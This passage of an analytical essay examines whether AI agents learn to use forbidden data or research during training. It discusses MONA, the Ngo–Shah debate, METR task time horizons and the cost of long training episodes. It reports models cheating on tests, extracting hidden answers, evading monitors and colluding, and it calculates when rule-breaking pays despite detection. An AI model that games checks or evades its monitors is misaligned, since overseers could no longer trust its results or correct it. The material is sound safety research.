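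The researchers expect that predicting a step's usefulness will often be the right choice, and their main language-model experiments used roughly this kind of approval. It is safer for the overseer to imagine how they would complete the project themselves, but then the agent gets no credit for plans that the overseer could recognise as good but not carry out.

Results can also gradually change what overseers approve. A laboratory might review its successful projects every month, note the early steps they shared, and tell its overseers to approve more steps like those. If forbidden reading contributed to some of the successes, overseers would start to approve the steps that led to it, even though each training update was still based on a single step. Heath describes a similar problem in automated science. An overseer who approves experiments that reach statistical significance rewards selective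 data collection, while one who checks only whether the agent followed a registered plan may prevent the agent from discovering anything.

MONA does not deter a violation that is rewarded within a single step. An agent that opens a file of test answers and submits them within the same hour-long step gets the full reward. The developer can shorten the steps, but the overseer must then judge more of them and may find it harder to tell what a few minutes of work contribute to a project. Lindner recommends choosing the longest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not undo. Most restricted inquiry is much less serious than that, so a step that meets this standard, such as an hour, may still leave plenty of time to use a forbidden database.

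### Ngo's objection and Shah's reply

Researchers had argued over short-sighted training for years before MONA. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that it makes training much harder without a clear gain in safety. To judge a step in advance, the overseer must foresee every mechanism the agent is supposed to learn, so it may need to be considerably more intelligent than the agent. With ordinary rewards, the overseer only has to recognise a good result.

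Ngo also argued that approval can create the same incentives as reward. Let M(s, a) be the approval for taking action a in state s, and let s′ be the state that follows. An ordinary agent with the reward

R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′)

has the same best policy as a short-sighted agent trained on M. Suppose that the overseer's approval of an action is 10, the best approval available in the next state is 8, and γ is 0.9. The equivalent reward is 10 − 7.2 = 2.8. An ordinary agent adds the discounted 7.2 that it can expect from the next state, and arrives at 10 again. This works for any approval function, provided the agent cannot interfere with its own training. So if a long-term plan is the best way to earn the reward, it is also the best way to earn the approval.

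Farquhar and colleagues prove a similar result for MONA. If approval equals the future reward that an optimal policy would collect, MONA also finds an optimal policy. They present this as evidence that MONA need not sacrifice performance, but if the reward is flawed, the optimal policy may be a reward hack.

In Ngo's main example, an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If the imagined propaganda persuades the overseer, the first paragraph gets a higher rating, and training reinforces the plan. An overseer who cannot imagine the book in that much detail is safe from the propaganda, but Ngo doubted that such an overseer could train an agent to do anything difficult. For example, an overseer who rewards an agent for making particular nuts and bolts for a rocket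 has to foresee in detail what they are for.

Shah agreed that giving approval is harder than giving reward if the reward is correct, that perfect approval can be converted into perfect reward, and that short-sighted training need not produce an agent that thinks only about the short term. But he argued that small errors in approval are less likely to lead to catastrophe than small errors in reward. Gaining power helps an agent collect most simple rewards, so a slightly wrong reward can make a catastrophe worthwhile to it. Under approval, the agent gains from seizing power only if the overseer thinks that seizing power is a good step, which a small error is unlikely to cause. He cited an agent that learned to drive a racing boat in circles because this scored points, though a person judging each action would not have approved of the circles.

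Ngo replied that a person giving rewards could also have penalised the circles. He also argued that an overseer who approves of actions because they lead to more berries will end up approving of power as a means of getting berries. Ngo and Shah disagreed about whether people can judge an action other than by estimating its consequences. Shah thought they often do, and he expected overseers, with help from AI systems, to be more capable than the agents they train. He conceded that an overseer training an agent more intelligent than the overseer would probably have to focus on consequences.

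Another participant in the discussion argued that a dangerous plan needs many separate approvals. If an overseer wrongly prefers the forbidden step one time in ten, and the errors are independent, the chance of ten such errors in a row is one in ten billion. Ngo did not think the errors would be independent, because the overseer judges every step by the same imagined outcome. An overseer who wrongly believes that a forbidden line of research is a promising permitted one will probably approve all ten steps.

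The later experiments partly support both Shah and Ngo. In the programming task, the approval didn't account for an important fault in the tests, but the agent still did not exploit it, as Shah would have predicted. When the approval came from a model's actual loan decisions, the hack returned, which supports Ngo's point about judging by consequences. Neither experiment involved an agent more capable than its overseer, the case in which Shah and Ngo came closest to agreeing.

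When Filan raised the example of the novel, Lindner granted that a manipulative long-term planner could be an optimal policy under MONA. But he said training was unlikely to produce one, because the small changes that lead towards it earn no extra approval. Filan then imagined an agent that designs chemicals and happens to make one that leaves its overseer slightly woozy and content. The overseer expects to enjoy the result and approves, so each slightly stronger version earns a little more approval. Lindner gave no reason why this could not happen in Filan's scenario, and said the question was how often a step that looks good now would also prepare a later hack.

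### Plans the overseer cannot follow

MONA makes an agent less likely to learn strategies that its overseer does not understand, including good ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the loss of such strategies may be smaller than the example suggests, since Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a good amateur to measure how far it could surpass its overseer.

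The amount lost depends on how much easier it is to judge a plan than to think of one. Lindner is optimistic about research because he often recognises a student's proposal as excellent even though he would not have come up with it himself. He thinks an agent trained on his approval could become a much better researcher than he is. The developer might stop the agent after an hour and ask whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result. The paper proves a weaker version of Lindner's claim, that if approval equals the score an expert would go on to achieve after each step, MONA's best policy scores at least as well as the expert.

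None of the published experiments tests this on research. The language-model tasks had two steps each, and the programming agent started from a prompt that told it to be a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve. Lindner said the team had begun with more complex settings, but the agents of the time did not explore them well enough to learn. He expected this to be much easier by 2025. Good approval also takes a lot of resources to produce, and he thought this probably outweighs what MONA saves in computation.

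The team also built an environment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude by taking turns winning for a penny. The agents tried this, and sometimes hid their limits in their opening bids, but settled on ordinary competitive bidding under both methods. The experiment therefore could not show whether MONA prevents agents from cooperating against their developer's wishes, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack.

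Farquhar and colleagues also note that a model with a character of its own might pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. MONA would not necessarily remove a beyond-episode goal that the agent already had.

The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and advised them to improve their monitoring first. They also warned against using a monitor's output as part of the reward in ordinary training, because the loan agent had learned to evade its monitor when trained that way. They thought MONA might be necessary sooner for a property so important that even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

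## How fast the length of tasks AI agents can complete is growing

MONA and short episodes change what training rewards, but they do not slow the rapid growth in what agents can do. In March 2023, the best models could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person three or four minutes. By February 2026, they could complete about half of those that take around 12 hours. A developer who kept to six-hour runs throughout that period would have ended up running a much more capable agent.

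### From human times to a task time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% task time horizon. To measure how long each task is, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, averaging about five years of experience, and asks them to complete it as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people complete it in one hour and four hours, it counts as two hours long. An agent then attempts every task six times, within limits on time and text, and METR checks the runs for reward hacking.

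For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the human working time, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a task of length h, the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model should complete 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is three hours. If b is 0.66, the curve is flatter and the 80% horizon drops to about an hour and a half, although the 50% horizon is still 12 hours.

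The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same curve, so the 80% horizon is not measured separately. In a list of the method's limitations for METR, one of the 2025 paper's main authors notes that better results on very long tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon. The 50% figure is also an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

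METR times people who have little background knowledge of the project, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who worked on the same code every day would usually be faster, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### From minutes to hours

METR recalculated its estimates in January 2026 with a larger set of 228 tasks. The first five rows below come from that update. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), gives METR's later figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

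| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
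| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The estimates depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's was 2 hours 18 minutes with the old collection and rose by 55% with the new one. METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so its current values for the older models may differ somewhat from those given here.

Since 2019, the 50% horizon has doubled about every 196 days. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay on the January update, puts recent growth at tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth is about 3.3 doublings a year, or one every 3.6 months.

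Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026. It added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than any in the original collection. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, some abilities continued to improve exponentially. The Newsroom America piece gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months, which would mean eightfold growth a year.

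### How certain the figures are

The most recent values in the table are also the least certain. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. Timothy Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The January collection had 31 tasks that METR put at eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the length of the rest.

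The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. If every task were really half as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend in several ways to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain task lengths, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

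An error that affected only the long tasks could distort the trend, because only recent models can complete them. The effect might still be modest. The horizon doubled about every 4.6 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and if Opus 4.6's true horizon were six hours instead of 12, the doubling time would be 5.2 months. ErnestScribbler also raises the possibility that more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the results. There isn't enough information in METR's public data to check this.

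METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and the estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. Using its standard agent software, METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested before. The model sometimes included code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary.

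These detours used forbidden means and could bring benefits within the same run. They also make the task time horizon harder to interpret. If METR counts a cheating run as a success, the horizon partly measures skill at breaking rules. If it counts the run as a failure, the horizon may understate what the model could have done honestly.

### Work that is hard to score

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too artificial to show much about whether AI will soon replace human workers. He draws partly on METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones: a program can score every task, no other agents take part, and few tasks penalise mistakes or require using a scarce resource carefully. Timothy Lee adds that in a real workplace, the goal may change during a task, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

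METR's November update included some tasks that programs cannot easily check. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports an explanation for why models do better at coding and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

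A developer training an agent to choose research directions by rewarding actual results might have to accept a reward horizon of months, because each score could take that long to arrive. If developers keep the reward horizon short and find no good substitute for the results, agents' progress on such work may remain slower than METR's main trend.

METR has also measured how well agents improve existing research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR let six models continue from an advanced stage of the contest, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

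METR estimates that each further 1% takes people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, and that most of the time goes into ideas that fail. It then calculates the budget below which an agent gives better value than a person. The highest such budget for any of the six models was $3,300, which would pay for 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour. METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain.

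*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. None of the six, including the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general ability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's internal figures come from its researchers' everyday work. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled to 46% between March and October 2026, and OpenAI estimates that the rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

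Fitting a METR-style curve to the two success rates for each month gives rough estimates of the horizons. With the task-length ranges placed at their geometric midpoints, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon grows from around 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon hardly changes, from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% mark lies well outside the range they cover, so the 80% estimates are especially uncertain. But they show how an agent could get much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

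The mix of work may explain part of this. Agents were much better at monitoring training runs than at launching them (35% success) or building environments for training and testing models (29%). If agents lack a skill that the harder kinds of work require, giving them a shorter task of the same kind may not help much. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* also notes OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If staff began to delegate harder work, the models improved more than the figures suggest.

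In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from Google and OpenAI to calculate the 80% horizon, the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He puts it at around nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for vague or impossible assignments and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's trend using Epoch's index are 41 times higher than the Google figure and 33 times higher than the OpenAI one. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates predict.

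Some of the gap comes from how people measure task length. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. If that full tenfold difference applied, the remaining gap would be only about three- or fourfold. The choice of 80% also matters, because if the curve for real work is flatter than the curve for tests, the gap will be wider at 80% than at 50%. Neither point explains the slow growth that Naam found. A constant difference in how people time tasks would change the level of the horizon but not its growth rate.

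### More detours fit inside the same episode

The developer sets the reward horizon, and it does not change as agents become able to complete longer tasks. But a more capable agent can complete more forbidden research within a six-hour run and still have time left to benefit from it.

The earlier threshold formula assumed that a detour always works. Suppose instead that it works with probability s, and that a failed detour uses up k hours and brings no gain. In an episode of T hours, with a productivity gain of g, the detour raises the expected score if

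s > k/(g × (T − k))

If an agent works five times as fast as a person, forbidden research that would take a person five hours takes the agent one hour. Suppose this detour comes in a six-hour run and would double the agent's output, so that g = 1. It is then worthwhile if it succeeds more than one time in five. On METR's curve with b = 1, that requires a 50% horizon above 1.25 hours.

| Human time for the forbidden research | Agent's time, out of 6 hours | Chance of success needed | 50% horizon needed |
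| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 hours | 1 hour | 20% | 1.25 hours |
| 10 hours | 2 hours | 50% | 10 hours |
| 12.5 hours | 2.5 hours | 71% | 31 hours |
| 15 hours | 3 hours | 100% | None is enough |

By METR's central estimates, o3 had passed the first of these horizons by April 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 had passed the second by February 2026. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has since estimated that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If Todd means the 50% horizon, models have roughly reached the third as well. All of this would have happened while the episode length stayed at six hours.

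Better success rates cannot raise the limit in the last row. A three-hour detour leaves the agent only three hours to use what it learned, which is just enough to break even if the detour always works. The limit of 15 human hours would rise if the agent worked faster, and would fall to five human hours if the run were cut to two hours.

If the task time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in about 12 months. An agent with a one-hour horizon has about a 9% chance of completing a forbidden project that would take a person ten hours. A year later its successor would have a 50% chance, and a year after that 91%. A developer who tested the first agent might conclude that the episode was short enough to discourage the project, when in fact the agent could not do the research.

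Greater ability also makes it easier to finish the assigned task honestly. Suppose a task is ten hours long and a forbidden dataset would cut it to five. An agent with a four-hour horizon has a 29% chance of finishing with permitted data and a 44% chance with the forbidden dataset. A 20% chance that the developer catches the violation and cancels the score lowers the 44% to 36%, which still favors breaking the rule. With a 40-hour horizon, the agent's chance is 80% with permitted data and 71% with the forbidden dataset, after the same allowance for being caught, so the incentive disappears. It returns if the developer gives the better agent tasks ten times as long, because the chances of success are then the same as before.

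### Why research may not follow the trend

METR's original trend had the horizon doubling every six or seven months and reaching 167 working hours, or one month of work, in 2030. If the horizon instead grows tenfold a year from 12 hours in February 2026, it reaches that length in about April 2027. Both projections assume that month-long research differs from the work METR tests only in length.

METR's list of limitations warns against that assumption. Most projects that take people months require collaboration, while all of METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no exchange with a person. It is therefore unclear whether an agent with a three-year horizon should be able to complete a three-year project alone or only with the feedback a manager would normally give. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer by sight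 than on software and research tasks.

*METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation. Companies can multiply their spending on reinforcement learning while it is a small part of the budget, but once it is a large part, it can't grow much faster than the budget as a whole.

AI's own contribution to AI research could instead speed up this growth. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that development there was moving roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. They measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check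 the conclusion. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If the doubling time did fall from 3.6 months to 1.8, a tenfold rise in task length would take six months.

The trend in task length probably predicts agents' ability to use forbidden means better than their ability to research forbidden subjects. Finding a hidden answer file or getting out of a sandbox is software work, and the agent knows at once whether it has succeeded, much as in METR's tests. Learning a forbidden field and deciding which of its ideas are worth pursuing takes judgement that models still lack. Some of that research also depends on physical processes that a more capable agent cannot speed up. An experiment that needs a cell culture grown for five days will produce results too late to raise the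 score of a six-hour run.

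## The demand for long autonomous research and the cost of training for it

Some research takes months even though it contains only a few weeks of work. An agent that writes code a hundred times as fast as a person still has to wait for slow experiments and try most bad ideas to find out that they are bad. AI companies want agents that can complete such projects on their own. But rewarding an agent for the outcome of a months-long project is slow and expensive, which keeps reward horizons short whether or not a developer is worried about forbidden research.

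### Why research takes long runs

One way of making a model more accurate might bring a 1% improvement in the first week and nothing afterwards. Another might bring nothing for five weeks, while the agent builds the tools it needs, and then 10% in the sixth. Anyone who compares the results at the end of week one, or even week five, will pick the first method. On a real project, nobody knows in advance how long to wait before comparing them.

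OpenAI describes its own research as a chain in which researchers design an improvement, write tests for it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and add the successful ideas to a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole chain, and an idea that did well in a small experiment might turn out to be worthless three months later.

An agent benefits from failed ideas only if it remembers them. If one of 20 ideas works and each takes a day to test, an agent that remembers its failures finds the working idea after 10.5 days on average. An agent that forgets them and picks at random each day takes 20 days on average.

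None of this strictly requires a long reward horizon. The forgetful agent needs a notebook, and an agent trained on one-hour tasks might keep a good one for months. Long projects themselves require a long running time and a high task time horizon. Rewarding the agent for the result of the whole project is the most direct way to train for them, but not the only one.

### What companies want

In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It said it had already reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim doesn't cover reliability, and a month later OpenAI's agents were still failing at most tasks of four to eight hours.

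OpenAI credits a long-running model with disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture. This is an early example of what such autonomy might produce, although the model also found ways around its restrictions. Mathematics suits this kind of work unusually well because a disproof may take a long time to find, but other people can check it without repeating the search.

OpenAI's researchers also use far more agent labour than before. Measured at OpenAI's list prices rather than its own costs, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day in mid-August and about $1,500 in September. In October, according to OpenAI, the median was $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile was $23,000. At the October median, a researcher would use $600,000 worth over 250 working days.

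*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* describes a survey of 101 research staff about what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports another internal poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. The choices in both polls were hypothetical.

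The spending and the survey are better evidence of demand for agents than of demand for long runs. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16. A researcher who runs 16 agents on short tasks still spends a great deal. The 2028 target is more direct evidence of demand for long runs, as is OpenAI's observation that researchers are delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often.

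### What people still do

At OpenAI, people still choose what to work on, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's six phases of AI research: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of it. Deciding is also the phase where it takes longest to find out whether a choice was right.

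Agents also needed steering during the work. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents were persistently weak at research judgement and planning experiments, and that some assignments looked finished but contained mistakes that needed substantial correction.

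OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. This is weak evidence because it relies on a few people's memories of who thought of what, but the change between September and November is in the expected direction.

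METR, an outside team, found something similar at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that development there had roughly doubled in pace, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, according to conclusions quoted in the newsletter thezvi. Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance, not from fully autonomous contributions, but METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised the finding in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

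METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the test scores, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures, estimating that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up does not carry over to a whole company. For example, if agents did half of a project's work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would finish only twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, agents would have to do 90% of the work. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks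 that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. As agents get better at short tasks, a company therefore gains more by automating the judgement that connects those tasks.

Suppose an agent does all the engineering for a paper without a mistake, but tests its new method only on problems that an older method already solves. Every short task counts as a success, yet an expert would reject the paper because the experiments could not show that the new method adds anything.

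### One score for thousands of actions

The obvious remedy is to train agents on whole projects and reward good results. An agent that takes a step every 30 seconds takes 20,160 steps in a week and about 259,000 in 90 days, but it gets only one score, at the end. Working out which actions earned that score is called credit assignment.

Common training methods barely attempt to work out which actions led to the score. GRPO, for example, treats every token in an attempt as equally responsible. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, calls this a crude approximation that works for shorter trajectories. In a long trajectory that fails, a wrong tool call on the third turn gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

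The smaller an action's effect on the chance of success, the more runs it takes to detect. Suppose half of all runs succeed, and an action raises the chance of success by ten percentage points. Distinguishing that effect from chance at two standard errors takes about 200 runs with the action and 200 without it. If the action adds only one point, as a single good decision in a month of work might, it takes about 20,000 runs of each kind. Training does not have to measure each action's effect separately, because errors partly cancel over many updates, but it still gets very little information about each decision in a project with thousands of small ones.

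This noise slows the learning of long forbidden detours as much as it slows the learning of long permitted plans. It protects less against a detour that greatly raises the score, and better credit assignment would weaken that protection further, because a method that correctly identifies the step responsible for a success will reinforce that step even if it was opening a forbidden database.

The most direct way to find out what an action contributed is to go back to that point, try something else and compare the results. For this to give an unbiased answer, according to Zhang, the developer has to restore the same state before each attempt, including anything in the environment that affects the outcome, and handle everything afterwards in the same way. That may be manageable for a web search, but to test one decision from day two of a seven-day project, the developer would have to restore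 every file, server and half-finished experiment, then rerun the remaining five days several times.

Reading the logs takes fewer resources but can fail completely. Zhang proves this with a small example that is easy to adapt to research. Suppose an agent uses dataset A when a server setting is off and dataset B when it is on. The setting is on half the time but never appears in the log, and every run succeeds. This could happen if A always works and B works only with the setting on, or if B always works and A works only with the setting off. Choosing A over B raises the average success rate by 50 points in the first case and lowers it by 50 in the second, yet the logs are identical. If A were a forbidden dataset, a reviewer who had only the logs could not tell whether it had helped.

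### Fifty-two updates a year

Long episodes also cost more per update. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer trains on 100 tasks with 16 attempts at each, and an hour of one agent's work costs $50. The runs behind each update cost $80,000 with one-hour episodes and $13.4 million with week-long episodes. If the 1,600 agents work around the clock, the yearly bill is about $700 million either way, but it pays for 8,760 updates with one-hour episodes and only 52 with week-long ones.

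A developer who gives up on long episodes would probably spend the money on short ones. In August, when OpenAI restricted work with its Astra model for security reasons, the number of processors assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models.

Spending more money cannot shorten the calendar time that long episodes take. A developer who waits for each episode's score before updating the policy can make about 52 successive updates a year with seven-day episodes, but only four with 90-day episodes. For comparison, the agent in the MONA programming experiment learned to write useless tests within about 500 training steps. The table shows how long 500 successive updates would take, excluding time for grading and for the updates themselves.

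| Episode length | Successive updates in a year | Time for 500 updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 8,760 | 3 weeks |
| 6 hours | 1,460 | 4 months |
| 7 days | 52 | 9.6 years |
| 90 days | 4 | 123 years |

Nobody knows how many updates a capable model would need to get better at month-long research, and it could be far fewer than 500. Slow grading further limits how many updates fit in a year. If a reviewer takes two days to grade each week-long project, the number falls from 52 to about 40.

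Running more copies of the agent in parallel provides more data for each update. A hundred times as many runs cut the random error in an average score by a factor of ten. But the copies in a round all follow the same policy, so none of them can learn from the others' results until the next round. An agent that has to learn to design a decent experiment before it can learn which experiments are worth running needs at least two rounds, however many copies run in the first.

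Starting a new batch every day instead of every week does not get around this. Scores then arrive daily and the developer can make 365 updates a year, but each score comes from a policy that is a week out of date. A change made on a Monday cannot show its results until the following Monday, so there are still only about 52 rounds a year in which the agent acts on what it learned in the previous round.

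Developers can also train on a prediction of the final score, which lets them update the policy in the middle of an episode. Reinforcement learning has long used such predictions, but their errors can compound over long spans. They also do not necessarily shorten the reward horizon. If the developer keeps correcting the predictor against what projects eventually achieve, an action's effects months later still influence how training rewards similar actions.

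Faster agents also relax the limit, at least for work done entirely on computers. If an agent finishes a 90-day project in nine days, the developer can update it about 40 times a year instead of four. The agent can also finish a ten-day detour into forbidden research in one day, so the shorter reward horizon doesn't rule out any more of that research than the longer one did. A faster agent gains little when most of the 90 days are spent waiting for a physical experiment or a large training run.

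### How long published training runs are

Published training methods use much shorter episodes than this. In Zhang's survey, a language model reasoning through a problem typically produces 500 to 30,000 tokens, while trajectories with tools last from 10 to somewhat more than 100 turns and often reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. One software-repair setup averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. At 30 seconds a turn, 100 turns take 50 minutes.

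Researchers also have reasons other than cost not to raise the limit. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained agents under different caps on the number of turns, scoring a run 0 if it reached the cap without finishing. The cap, which they call an "interaction horizon", limits running time directly. It also limits the reward horizon, because the only reward comes when the run ends. Success rose with the cap up to a point that depended on the task, then levelled off while the cost kept growing. *Elastic Horizon* also cites earlier experiments in which agents that started with a large allowance of turns wasted them, and training sometimes collapsed.

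Earlier methods therefore began with short runs and lengthened them on a fixed schedule. Elastic Horizon raises or lowers the cap according to how many turns the agent's successful runs take. It finds the number of turns within which 90% of those runs finish, adds a small margin, and moves the cap part of the way to that total. For example, if 90% of successful runs finish within 20 turns and the margin is 5, the target is 25. Moving a fifth of the way there from a cap of 50 gives a new cap of 45. On two tests of tool use, with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, this method had the best success rates of those compared and used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step. The most useful cap was below 50 turns, so the developer had no reason to use a longer reward horizon for these tasks. Harder tasks and better agents can raise the most useful cap.

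Some tasks do need a higher token limit. In *LEXIHORIZON*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) trained a web-search agent for tasks where a slightly wrong search term misses the evidence, so the agent has to keep rewording its queries. An agent that reaches the limit before answering cannot earn the reward for a correct answer, however good its search was. Doubling the limit from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens raised the share of runs with a valid answer from 67% to 99.9%.

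Even with the extra space, the agent's reward stayed flat until the researchers also removed all but the five most recent search results from its view, while keeping all of its own reasoning. They then added an effort bonus of 0.5% of the accuracy reward per tool call, up to 15%, which the agent gets only if its answer is at least partly right. The finished model beat its starting point on all three tests, by up to 8.7 percentage points, and wrote fewer tokens on average. If restrictions apply, this kind of bonus would also count queries to forbidden sources as effort unless the designers exclude them.

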